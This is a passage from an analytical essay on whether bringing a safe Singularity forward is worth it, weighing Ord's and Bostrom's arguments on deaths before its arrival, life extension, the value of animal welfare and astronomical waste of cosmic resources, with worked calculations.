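The blogger also understates the case for speed by allowing that slowing down might be better if moving ends were 15 times as likely and futures with fixed ends only 10 times as valuable. At those odds, the chance of a fixed end is 1 in 16, so the expected gain from speed in the running example is 100/16 − 1 = 5.25. Slowing down would be better only if the final year of a future with a fixed end were worth less than 16 times the present one. The blogger also raises the more serious worry that haste makes people careless and so makes a self-inflicted end more likely, which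 would change the odds.

Other defenders of progress have answered Ord by changing his assumptions. In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a discussion on the Progress Forum, one participant doubted that distant value should count in full. Another recommended the work of the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster development can make an eventual catastrophe less likely, partly because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Their argument can't support hastening a Singularity that is certain to arrive safely, because the years before it would then carry no risk of extinction.

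### A present worth less than nothing

If the end of the future comes a year sooner along with the Singularity, we skip a year of the present. That is a loss only if the year is worth living through. If the present has negative value, skipping a year of it is a gain. Someone might think the present has negative value because the suffering of animals in factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives.

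Suppose the world is worth −1 a year until the Singularity ends factory farming, and 100 a year afterwards. The default total is −20 + 98,000 = 97,980. If both the Singularity and the end of humanity come a year sooner, the total is −19 + 98,000 = 97,981. The earlier Singularity now gains 1 instead of losing 1 if the end moves with it, and gains 101 instead of 99 if the end is fixed. It is therefore better for any k from 0 to 1.

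A commenter put this argument to Ord, who found it interesting but very different from the usual case for progress, whose supporters tend to think the world is already good. The argument also depends on what will end factory farming. If factory farming ends at a certain stage of development, an earlier Singularity could bring that end forward, and Ord agreed there is a strong case for this. If a ban were due on a fixed date before the Singularity, the skipped year would come after the ban and might well be good. Greater wealth could also increase the demand for meat before technology supplies a substitute.

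Ord's curve measures the value of humanity, and he notes that it would need adjusting to count improvements in animals' lives. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a forum discussion of his approach, he explained that the curve was never meant to cover all the value in the universe. Counting animals also affects the value of the time after humanity ends, because wild animals could outlive us and the world might still contain a good deal of happiness or suffering. With k = 1, hastening the Singularity by a year in effect replaces a year of the present with a year of the world after humanity, which is an improvement only if the world would be better without people than it is now.

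The assumption that life after the Singularity is far better must then cover animals too. If people became much happier but farmed a hundred times as many animals in the same conditions, the world's value per year might fall from −1 to −100. If the future ends at a fixed date, bringing the Singularity forward by a year would replace a year at −1 with a year at −100, a loss of 99.

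## The people who die before it arrives

In the sums so far, a year at 100 counts the same whether the people enjoying it were alive when somebody hastened the Singularity or were born afterwards. But many people alive today will die before the default date, and an earlier Singularity would arrive while some of them were still alive.

### Deaths per day

In *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, a mailing list post, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that stopping 150,000 deaths a day was "one of the primary moral drivers behind the Singularity". Unlike the race against nanotechnology, this would still be a reason to hurry if the Singularity were certain to happen.

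Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who studies ageing and advised the Singularity Institute, made a narrower version of the argument at a conference in 2006. De Grey (2007) said in *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* that defeating ageing would save 100,000 lives a day. The number is lower because it leaves out deaths from other causes. He hoped that intelligent machines would speed up medicine, but he wasn't sure that the Singularity would be good and thought it might be possible for progress to go too fast.

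Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* describes a kingdom that feeds its people to a dragon, which stands for ageing, until engineers build a missile that can kill it. Bostrom concludes that if a cure for ageing takes 25 years instead of 24, more people than live in Canada will die as a result. He puts the rate at about 70 lives a minute, which is roughly 100,000 a day or 37 million a year. Even so, the king refuses to launch a week early and save 700,000 people, because a miss would set the project back by four years. The equal quality assumption rules out this reason for waiting.

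By 2026 Bostrom was using a figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes. Statistics Times, a website that compiles population data, gives 170,930 for 2024 and 174,349 for 2026.

These counts support an argument for speed only if we assume that the Singularity would end ageing and most disease for everyone still alive when it comes. Bostrom expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases, along with therapies that restore old and sick people to youthful health. Ending ageing matters more. Kuruc and Manley point out in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging* that ageing causes most deaths even in the least developed regions, and that most people who die in a given year are among the 12 per cent of the population older than 70. The argument also assumes that the cures would reach everyone at once, which a later section questions.

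Even if the premise is true, people will still die of accidents and other causes. Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of 1 in 1,400 after the Singularity, or about 16,000 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people. A Singularity that comes a day earlier would therefore prevent nearly 160,000 deaths that day, though those people would still die, on average 1,400 years later.

Hastening the Singularity saves people who are dying now only if it is already about to happen. If the default date is 2050, bringing it forward by a day saves those who would have died on the last day before it, but does nothing for anyone who dies in 2030. Some of those who would die in 2050 have not been born yet, so the person-affecting view leaves them out.

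### Why the date matters so much to people already alive

On the impersonal view, deaths before the Singularity may make little difference to the total. If the world afterwards can support a certain number of people, others can be born in place of those who die just before it, and instantaneous value will be as high as it would have been otherwise. The loss is then the extra year spent at the old level of value, which the earlier sums already include.

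This depends on whether new people take the place of the dead. Kuruc and Manley argue that delaying ageing is good on a wide range of ethical views because the same number of people would live more and better years. If saving today's people doesn't reduce the number born later, their extra years add to the total on the impersonal view too.

On the person-affecting view, nobody can replace someone who has died, so it matters whether people alive today live to see the Singularity. Bostrom (2003) thought it overconfident to put the chance of a Singularity or a breakthrough in life extension within our lifetimes below 1 per cent. Even a small chance could matter a great deal if people who survived until then could live for an extremely long time.

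*Premature Death as a Normative Concept*, a paper on early death and public health, describes deprivationism as the view that death harms people to the extent that it deprives them of good things they would otherwise have had. Someone who dies of a stroke at 85 might ordinarily lose five years of life. If the stroke comes the day before a Singularity, the same person loses 1,400 years. An inevitable Singularity therefore makes the deaths shortly before it far worse than they would be without one. Kuruc and Manley similarly point out that some people will die just before a treatment for ageing arrives, and that they would have had more years of healthy life if others had worked harder on it earlier.

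### Bostrom's model without AI risk

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom models how the arrival date affects the life expectancy of people already alive. The full model includes a risk that superintelligence kills everyone, but under the equal quality assumption the date doesn't affect that risk, and in the simplest case the risk is zero.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. This is roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. The figure is probably slightly low, because people who have reached 30 have already survived the dangers of childhood. He also assumes that after the Singularity, everyone has the same yearly chance of dying as a healthy person in their early twenties in a developed country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

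The model treats the death rate as constant both before and after the Singularity. With a constant rate, average remaining life is 1 divided by the rate, so the rate before, m0, is 1/40 and the rate after, m1, is 1/1,400. If the Singularity comes t years from now, a person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) / m1.

The first term is the number of years that people can expect to live before the Singularity. In the second term, e^(−m0 t) is the chance of surviving until then, and 1/m1 is the life expectancy of those who do. With Bostrom's numbers, this becomes

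E(t) = 40 + 1,360 × e^(−t/40).

Each further year of delay therefore costs about 34 × e^(−t/40) years of expected life per person.

| Years until the Singularity | Share of today's people still alive | Expected life-years per person | Cost of one further year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,400 | 34 |
| 10 | 78% | 1,099 | 26 |
| 20 | 61% | 865 | 21 |
| 50 | 29% | 430 | 10 |
| 100 | 8% | 152 | 3 |

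The 34 is the average number of years of life each person would lose if a Singularity that could happen today were delayed by a year. During that year, 1 person in 40 dies and loses 1,400 years of expected life, which averages 35 years for each person alive today. Everyone else lives one more ordinary year and still has 1,400 years to come, so the extra year reduces the average loss to 34.

The survivors are in the same position as a civilisation whose end date moves with the Singularity. They live equally long after the Singularity whenever it happens, so bringing it a year sooner only removes a year of ordinary life beforehand. If life were no better afterwards, they would have a slight reason to prefer delay. In this version of the model, only the people who would otherwise have died waiting benefit from an earlier Singularity.

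Delay loses fewer lives the further away the default date is, because fewer of today's people would still be alive to save. In this model, if that date is a century away, 92 per cent of today's people die before it, and moving it by a year makes no difference to most of them.

### The model's death rate

A death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, would mean 205 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, or about 560,000 a day. But *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), whose figures Our World in Data keeps up to date, puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, about 0.77 per cent of the population. The model therefore starts with more than three times as many deaths as really occur, and more than three times the 170,000 a day that Bostrom gives in the same paper as the model.

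With the observed number of deaths, the cost of delaying the Singularity from today to a year from now is

1,400 × (63 million ÷ 8.2 billion) − 1 ≈ 10.8 − 1 = 9.8

years of expected life per person, instead of 34. This is still a very large loss. Across the whole population, it comes to about 80 billion years of life.

The model overstates the deaths because it gives everyone the same chance of dying every year. In reality, the risk is low for most of life and rises steeply in old age. If it stayed at 0.77 per cent a year, people would have 130 years left on average, instead of 40. No constant rate can match both the number of people who die today and the years that people have left.

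To avoid the problem, we can calculate the loss from each year of delay using the number of deaths in that year. The loss is 1,400 times the share of today's people who die that year, minus the share still alive. Over all future years, these losses add up to the total loss from never having a Singularity, which is 1,400 − 40 = 1,360 years per person. This total is the same however the deaths are spread over time, so if the loss from delay is smaller in the early years than in Bostrom's model, it must be larger later.

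Ritchie and Mathieu report that annual deaths will probably keep rising for decades as the world's population ages. Suppose that in some future year 70 per cent of today's people are still alive and 100 million of them die. A further year's delay would then mean a loss of 1,400 × (100 million ÷ 8.2 billion) − 0.7, or about 16 years of life per person. Hardly anyone alive now would live another hundred years without a breakthrough, so the average loss over the next century is close to 14 years of life per person for each year of delay.

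The correction therefore weakens the case for speed if the Singularity is close, but strengthens it if the Singularity is several decades away. In Bostrom's model, a year's delay does the most harm now and steadily less over time. With realistic death rates, the harm rises for a few decades, then falls to zero as the last of today's people die. When the model includes the option of waiting for safer AI, overstating the early harm also makes waiting look worse than it should over the next few years.

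The result also depends heavily on the premise about ageing. Bostrom considers a case where superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be untreatable. At the observed death rate, a year's delay would then gain people about half a year of life on average (1 − 60 × 0.0077 ≈ 0.54), because few would die during the year and the survivors would start their 60 years later. Delaying the Singularity from today would shorten lives on average only if people could expect to live for more than about 130 years after it.

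### Age, health and poverty

The same calculation works for one person. If q is someone's chance of dying within the year, delaying the Singularity from today to a year from now reduces that person's life expectancy by about 1,400 × q − 1 years.

| Chance of dying within the year | Cost of a year's delay in expected life-years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.9 |
| 0.07% (a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country) | 0 |
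| 0.77% (the world average) | 10 |
| 5% | 69 |
| 50% | 699 |

Someone with an even chance of surviving the year has about 70 times as much at stake as the average person, while a healthy 20-year-old has almost nothing at stake. This is because Bostrom set the death rate after the Singularity to the rate that healthy 20-year-olds already have, so the Singularity doesn't make the coming year any safer for them. They benefit by not growing old, and a short delay doesn't take that away, but many of them would die during a delay of 50 years.

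The table leaves out the assumption that life after the Singularity is far better. If a year afterwards is worth 100 ordinary years, a year's delay loses the 20-year-old the equivalent of 1,400 × 100 × (1/1,400) − 1 = 99 ordinary years, as in the running example. The average person loses about 1,075. Nearly everyone then has a reason to want the Singularity sooner, though the old and the sick still have the strongest one.

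Bostrom says the poor and the miserable should also prefer an early date. This makes most sense when superintelligence might kill everyone, because people with worse lives have less to lose. Without that risk, a person's present quality of life affects only the value of the ordinary year that an earlier Singularity replaces. If that year is worth 0.5 instead of 1, the average person's loss from delay rises only from 9.8 to 10.3.

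Poverty matters more because poor people tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. People in poor countries are younger on average, which narrows the gap in remaining years, but Bostrom says the gap does not close. Remaining years are a good guide to who has most to lose from a long delay, but the loss from a one-year delay depends on the share of people who die that year, which can be higher in a rich country with many old people than in a poor country with many children.

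These differences would lead to conflict if the Singularity became safer with time, because the young could wait for a safer one while the old would risk dying first. But as long as an earlier Singularity would be just as good as a later one, the young have little or nothing to gain from waiting. Many of them also have a reason to want it sooner because they care about their parents and grandparents.

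### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. This view differs from the idea that badly off people benefit more from the same resources. Bostrom gives the example of a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred dollars might help this person as much as it would help a poor person, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person.

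Giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for speed if people about to die count as badly off. For example, if benefits to those who would die within the year counted double, the loss from delaying the Singularity by a year from today would rise from 9.8 to 2 × 10.8 − 1, or about 20.5. But whether a dying 85-year-old is badly off depends on how we measure how well off someone is.

If people are worse off the less time they have left, the old and the sick get priority, and speed matters more. If people are worse off the less time they have already had, children get priority over the old, and speed matters less. Bostrom finds the second view implausible. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let whoever takes it live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim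 merely for having lived fewer years.

We could instead look at the total length of each person's life, which is 30 years for both patients. Bostrom suggests that in rich countries this would somewhat favour the old, because people now around 80 can expect the shortest total lives. Children will benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. In poor countries, many infants die and so have the shortest lives, and Bostrom leaves the overall effect there open.

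It isn't clear how much of a 1,400-year life should get priority. An 85-year-old whom the Singularity saves may be badly off beforehand, but after another century they will have lived longer than anyone in history. A prioritarian who considers whole lives would give extra weight to the first few added decades and much less to the rest.

The later years might also be worth less to the person who lives them. Bostrom models this with a standard formula from economics, in which each additional year adds less than the one before. When the formula uses a typical value from health economics, living for 1,400 more years is worth about 14 times as much as living for 40 more years, instead of 35 times. This weakens the argument from daily deaths but falls far short of defeating it.

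### Whether seventy years are enough

A more radical view is that a life can be full. Bostrom compares it to a cup with limited capacity. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer than that adds little. He distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, that everyone should have a chance at a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, while a full cup would still be about 70.

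If the "full cup" view is right, most deaths in the daily count don't matter to the argument, because most people who die are over 70. Fewer than 32 million people a year die younger, and each loses at most 70 years that count. Averaged over 8.2 billion people, their combined loss is less than 0.3 years per person, compared with 9.8 years on Bostrom's assumptions.

There is still a case for speed, because the years before 70 could be better. On this view, each person's seventieth birthday is a fixed end date, so a year's delay replaces a good year with an ordinary one for everyone under 70, and they never get it back. If a good year is worth 100 ordinary years and 88 per cent of people are under 70, the average loss is about 0.88 × 99 = 87 ordinary years per person. That is much less than the 1,075 we get by counting all 1,400 years.

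Bostrom replies that people who hold the "full cup" view are probably confusing age with what usually comes with it. Old age now brings illness, loneliness, pain and a loss of independence, so understandably many people don't want more of it. If they and their friends and families could be healthy again, it is hard to see why their lives should stop being worth extending just because they had turned 70.

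The best-known defence of dying at about this age, the doctor and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel's 2014 essay "Why I Hope to Die at 75", supports the reply. Emanuel argued that physical and mental decline after 75 makes the remaining years a burden, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (Ringel, Ringel and Caplan, 2025). His objection is to decline, which the argument from daily deaths assumes the Singularity would end.

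Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. When the researchers asked how much of a year they would trade for excellent health during the remainder, over two-thirds would part with no more than a month, and people who answered on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live. The study is good evidence that very old people value another year of life even when they are ill, but it doesn't show how much they would value another thousand years.

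Another objection is that life has meaning because it ends. The bioethicist Leon Kass has argued that we appreciate a flower more because we know it will wither. Ringel and colleagues answer that most people would be delighted if a tulip lasted an extra month. They add that research on ageing offers no prospect of immortality. Bostrom's model doesn't assume immortality either, since everyone in it eventually dies.

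Kuruc and Manley suggest imagining that humans had evolved to stay healthy for 20 years longer, so that the decline we now see at 70 began at 90. Nobody in that world would want the decline to start 20 years earlier to make life more meaningful. This is an effective argument against treating 70 as special, but someone could still believe that more life adds little beyond some limit, perhaps 200 or 500 years. A limit of 200 years would make each death a much smaller loss, but most people who die today would still fall well short of a full life.

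Many people say they don't want much longer lives. In a 2013 survey that Kuruc and Manley cite, 51 per cent disagreed that it would be good for society if treatments let the average person live to at least 120, while 41 per cent agreed. But the wording matters. When a different survey in 2022 described slowing ageing as a way to prevent cancer, dementia and heart disease, 69 per cent supported research on it.

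Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for modelling people's well-being while mostly ignoring their preferences, including their concern for future generations. Haggstrom also criticises him for saying nothing about consent. The main objection is to Bostrom's willingness to risk everyone's life, and it doesn't apply if the Singularity is sure to go well. But preferences could matter even then. An earlier Singularity wouldn't force anyone to live for centuries, since people could refuse the treatment, but those who refused would still have to live in a society where nearly everyone else had accepted it.

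### If medicine gets there first

Medicine might also end ageing before the Singularity, in which case fewer people would die while waiting. At today's death rate, delaying the Singularity from today by a year would lose 9.8 years of life per person. If the death rate fell by half, the loss would be 4.4 years, and if it fell by 90 per cent, about 0.1 years. The remaining reason for speed would be that life after the Singularity is better, as in the running example.

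Bostrom agrees that this could make a long wait much more acceptable, even before the treatment exists. Suppose we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. A 50-year wait for the Singularity would then mean about five years at today's risk of death and 45 years at a tenth of it. The total risk would be about the same as waiting 9.5 years at today's level.

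He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although a lot depends on it. He thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. A breakthrough is therefore more plausible if the Singularity is still decades away. With realistic death rates, delay would also cause the most deaths in those decades, so a breakthrough before the Singularity would weaken the argument where it is otherwise strongest.

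De Grey was more optimistic in 2006, arguing that a partial treatment for ageing could keep people alive until a better one arrived. De Grey calls the point where treatments improve fast enough to do this "longevity escape velocity", and gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 25 or 30 years, by the early or middle 2030s. The estimate assumed good funding for the first ten years, and de Grey said unexpected obstacles could easily stretch the wait to 100 years.

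Research on ageing has received little funding. Kuruc and Manley report that in 2022 only $390 million of the US National Institutes of Health's $45 billion budget went to its division for the biology of ageing. According to the review *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, research on one disease at a time takes up more than 99 per cent of the agency's research support. Researchers have slowed ageing in many animals, and the drug rapamycin has extended the healthy lives of mice by 25 per cent. But Kuruc and Manley think the field is too young for anyone to know how hard it will be to find treatments for humans. They expect treatments to come eventually, so they see extra research as a way to bring the date forward. That research could therefore save some of the same people as an earlier Singularity.

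Yudkowsky now recommends this route. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if superintelligence were safe, more people would die if it were delayed. They oppose haste because they expect it to kill everyone, a danger that the equal quality assumption sets aside for now. They also name other ways to help people who are dying today: ordinary medical research, AI systems that work only on medicine, and preserving people's brains after death until future doctors can revive them.

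Brain preservation would reduce the years of life lost to delay, even if people kept dying at the same rate. If it gave everyone who died a 20 per cent chance of waking up after the Singularity, the loss from delaying the Singularity from today by a year would fall from 9.8 to 7.6 years of life per person. With a 90 per cent chance, the loss would be close to zero, because nearly everyone who died waiting would still wake up after it.

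## Cosmic resources lost to delay

About 8 billion people are alive today, but far more could live at any one time if civilisation spreads to other stars. This matters a great deal on the impersonal view. In the 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many of these lives humanity loses by spreading later.

The estimate applies to the date of the Singularity because, under the equal quality assumption, ships leave the solar system a fixed number of years after the Singularity, whenever it happens. If it happens a year sooner, they leave a year sooner.

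### How many lives a second

Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, and estimates that it has about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so computers using all the stars could perform 10⁵⁵. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a person's surroundings would add little to this. The supercluster could therefore support 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at once.

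If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a LessWrong post, calculates that at this rate a delay of 10⁻¹⁹ seconds loses as many lives as there are people on Earth.

Several of these inputs are speculative. The 10⁴² comes from an unpublished manuscript about computers that nobody knows how to build, and estimates of the brain's processing power are rough. The calculation also assumes that simulated brains would have experiences. If they wouldn't, the 10³⁸ lives would be worth nothing.

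Bostrom therefore gives a second estimate that counts only biological humans. If 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose over 10¹³ lives. At that rate, a delay of a thousandth of a second would lose more lives than there are people today. This estimate still assumes that people can reach and settle nearly every star, but it doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious.

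The astronomer Milan Ćirković had published a much higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, the year before. Bostrom set it aside because it assumes that people could use all of the supercluster's lost energy. The exact number doesn't matter to Bostrom's argument, as long as it is huge.

Moving from lost lives to lost value also requires some moral premises. Possible people must count, and their lives must be worth living. One person's welfare must not count for less because many other people are happy, and a good must not count for less because it comes later. Bostrom thinks the last two conditions can be relaxed. Someone might value diversity, for example, which would increase more and more slowly as the population grew. The loss would still be enormous if a significant part of what this person values kept adding up. A modest discount on future goods would not change the conclusion either.

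### What a year's delay destroys

Bostrom's paper opens by describing suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms". Light that leaves a star before anyone can collect it is lost for good, and Bostrom's estimates count the lives it could have supported. But most of a star's energy never becomes light. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a typical star radiates about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its life. The rest remains, and a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to use some of it.

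One way to get more energy from matter than stars do would be to drop it into a black hole. Ord (2021) writes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, about 84 times the share that a star like the Sun gives off in its lifetime. Ord concludes that if people could do this or something similar, the starlight they missed before arriving would be insignificant. The engineering would be difficult. Bostrom's estimate of the absolute loss would not change, because the escaped light could still have supported the same number of people, but the loss would be a much smaller share of the energy available.

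Galaxies are also moving out of reach. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a ship that left today could never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both put this distance at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies are within it. Each year the boundary moves inwards by about one light year relative to the galaxies, and about three more galaxies become unreachable.

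Bostrom's estimates don't include this loss. The Virgo Supercluster is so close that it will stay within reach for about 100 billion years, so a year's delay wouldn't put any of its galaxies out of reach. The three lost galaxies are the farthest of all the reachable ones. Ord calculates that even light needs more than 100 billion years to get to the farthest 1 per cent. By the time anyone arrived, stars like the Sun would have burned out, leaving dim red dwarfs, the remains of dead stars and some gas. If starlight is all that people can use, each of these galaxies is worth less than a nearby one.

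The table compares the losses, taking the Sun's lifetime as 10 billion years.

| What a year's delay loses | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Galaxies that pass out of reach | 1 in 5 billion |
| Light from a star like the Sun, if people can use only starlight | 1 in 10 billion |
| The same light, if people could instead use 5.7% of the star's mass | 1 in 840 billion |

According to Ord, waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours, would still be within reach. These percentages are nearly the same for any ship travelling at 2 per cent of the speed of light or more, but slower ships can reach far fewer galaxies to begin with. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach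 only a thousandth as much matter.

Strictly speaking, the lost galaxies conflict with the equal quality assumption, because a civilisation that starts a year later has slightly less universe to settle and so can't have exactly as good a future. The difference is at most one part in 5 billion, which is small enough to count as a loss from delay while keeping the assumption.

The figures also depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy driving the expansion stays at a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, ships could eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies, and a year's delay would put none of them out of reach. If it accelerated much faster than expected, space would tear galaxies and even atoms apart on a fixed date, and each year before then would be more valuable. Ord says current measurements fit the standard model but don't yet exclude these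 alternatives.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

Some resources might be worth more later, in which case a civilisation would have no reason to use them quickly. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this is true of energy. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information in a computer is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and is cooling as it expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and the same energy could then support up to 10³⁰ times as much computation.

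At that temperature, the mass of the Earth could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. If what people value depends on computation, as it would for simulated minds, a patient civilisation should therefore collect matter, guard it and wait. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest that older civilisations might already be doing it. Ord cautions that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably in such cold.

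Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the gain from waiting is mostly illusory. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer has to release its waste heat into the background of space. But the universe contains things at different temperatures, such as hot stars and cold gas, and a computer can use those differences to erase its errors. Erasing one bit of error uses up one bit of order, however warm space is at the time. Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up all such differences within it.

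This is a strong objection because it challenges an assumption the argument needs but doesn't defend. Bennett and colleagues checked with Sandberg that they had summarised the argument fairly. They also admit that both sides rely on a simplified description of the background radiation, and that a more realistic one might undermine both the original argument and their reply.

This disagreement matters less for the date of the Singularity than it seems to, because delay loses the same share of potential lives either way. If waiting multiplies the value of energy by 10³⁰, using energy a year later loses nothing, but the starlight that escapes in the meantime would have been worth 10³⁰ times as much if someone had saved it. Many more lives are then lost, but the remaining energy can support more lives in the same proportion. If Bennett and colleagues are right that energy is worth the same whenever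 it is used, delay again loses only the energy that escapes before anyone can take control of it. They even think the cooling of space gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as it can.

Either way, an earlier start gives people the chance to save resources that would otherwise disappear. If they are living off a fixed stock, starting a year earlier doesn't add a whole year of life at the highest level, because they would also run out sooner, as in the earlier example of a civilisation with 98,020 units to use.

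### Other civilisations

The discussion so far has assumed that the galaxies are empty. If other civilisations are also expanding, a late start could let them settle some of those galaxies before we do. Bostrom limited his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster partly for this reason, since the larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled part of it by the time we arrive.

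Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate how common such rivals are. Life probably had to pass several very unlikely steps to reach our level, and most of the time available for this is still to come, on planets around long-lived stars. Humanity therefore seems to have appeared surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any species that finds it empty must have appeared before then. In their model, these civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We could meet one of them 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

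If they are right, humanity's share is much smaller than 20 billion galaxies, and the three that pass out of reach each year would have gone to someone else anyway. A year's delay would instead lose a thin layer at the border of humanity's share. When two civilisations expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light, and one starts a year later, they meet half a light year closer to where the late one began. At the density of galaxies that Ord uses, 10 million galaxies fill a sphere with a radius of about 1.4 billion light years. Shortening that radius by half a light year removes about one part in a billion. This is roughly five times the fraction lost to the expansion of space, but of a much smaller total, so the loss is about a hundredth of a galaxy per year of delay instead of three. The calculation is rough and leaves out the expansion of space.

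On the impersonal view, a galaxy that goes to another civilisation may still be put to good use. Another LessWrong post, *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, discusses the hypothesis that if humanity never spread into space, other civilisations would take most of the resources (at least 84 per cent, by the estimate in the series it belongs to) and create about as much value with them. If the hypothesis is right, other civilisations would make up for most of the value humanity loses by being late. This depends on whether aliens would create anything we have reason to value, and nobody has evidence about that.

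There may also be no rivals. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that, given how little we know about the origin of life, we may well be alone in the Milky Way or even in the observable universe. Astronomers have looked for galaxies that give off the waste heat of a civilisation using most of their starlight, and found no obvious cases. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) takes this as evidence that such civilisations are rare or absent, but points out that quieter ones could have escaped notice. Hanson and colleagues argue instead that a civilisation expanding fast enough would usually arrive soon after its light did, so we shouldn't expect to see one coming.

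### Why the share is so small

In the biological version of Bostrom's estimate, a year's delay loses about 10²¹ lives. If the stars of the supercluster shone for 10 billion years, they could support 10³¹ lives, so the year's loss is one part in 10 billion. With simulated people, both numbers are 10¹⁵ times larger, which leaves the share the same. That share depends only on how quickly the resources disappear, so disagreements about computing power or the number of people per star don't affect it.

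The entry on astronomical waste on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, gives a general reason to expect that only a small share of the universe's potential is lost each year. The universe has existed for roughly 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if it were losing much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential annually.

Ord, whose book *The precipice* (2020) warns against a "grand strategy of haste", thinks the share of resources lost is what matters. If a year's delay let people build ships one part in 5 billion faster, or do one part in 5 billion more good in each galaxy, it would make up for the resources lost. Bostrom concluded for the same reason that safety matters far more than speed, as a later section discusses.

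But the share lost matters only if delay has some benefit to weigh against it. Under the equal quality assumption it has none, because a later Singularity doesn't bring better ships or better societies. An extra 10²¹ lives is then a very large gain, even though it is a tiny part of the whole.

That gain would be much smaller if additional people mattered less once there were a great many. The table compares 10²³ people in the supercluster with 10¹⁰ on Earth, roughly today's population, and assumes that lives in the supercluster are no better than ours. The last column gives the benefit of reaching the larger population a year sooner, where 1 is the value of a year of the present world.

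| How value grows with population | Value of 10²³ people relative to 10¹⁰ | Benefit of one year |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to it | 10¹³ times | 10¹³ |
| With its square root | 3.2 million times | 3.2 million |
| With its logarithm | 2.3 times | 1.3 |
| Not at all above 10¹⁰ | 1 | 0 |

If value grows with the square root of population, settling the supercluster a year sooner is still worth millions of years of the present world, but if it grows with the logarithm, the gain is worth little more than one year. Someone who holds the logarithmic view could still care a great deal about an earlier Singularity, but mainly because it would improve life on Earth, which doesn't require settling other stars. Bostrom's point about mixed values applies here too. If even a millionth of what matters grew in proportion to population, that part alone would make settling a year sooner worth 10 million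 present years.

### Whether unborn lives can be wasted

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that it is a loss when a person who could have existed never does. People who hold the person-affecting view reject this assumption because nobody is there to suffer the loss, so they don't count the 10²⁹ lives a second as a loss.

People alive today still have an interest in cosmic resources. If they survived and divided 20 billion galaxies among themselves, each would get more than two, and losing three galaxies a year would hardly affect anyone. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, although future technology might offer better ways to turn resources into well-being, such as much longer lives and greater mental powers.

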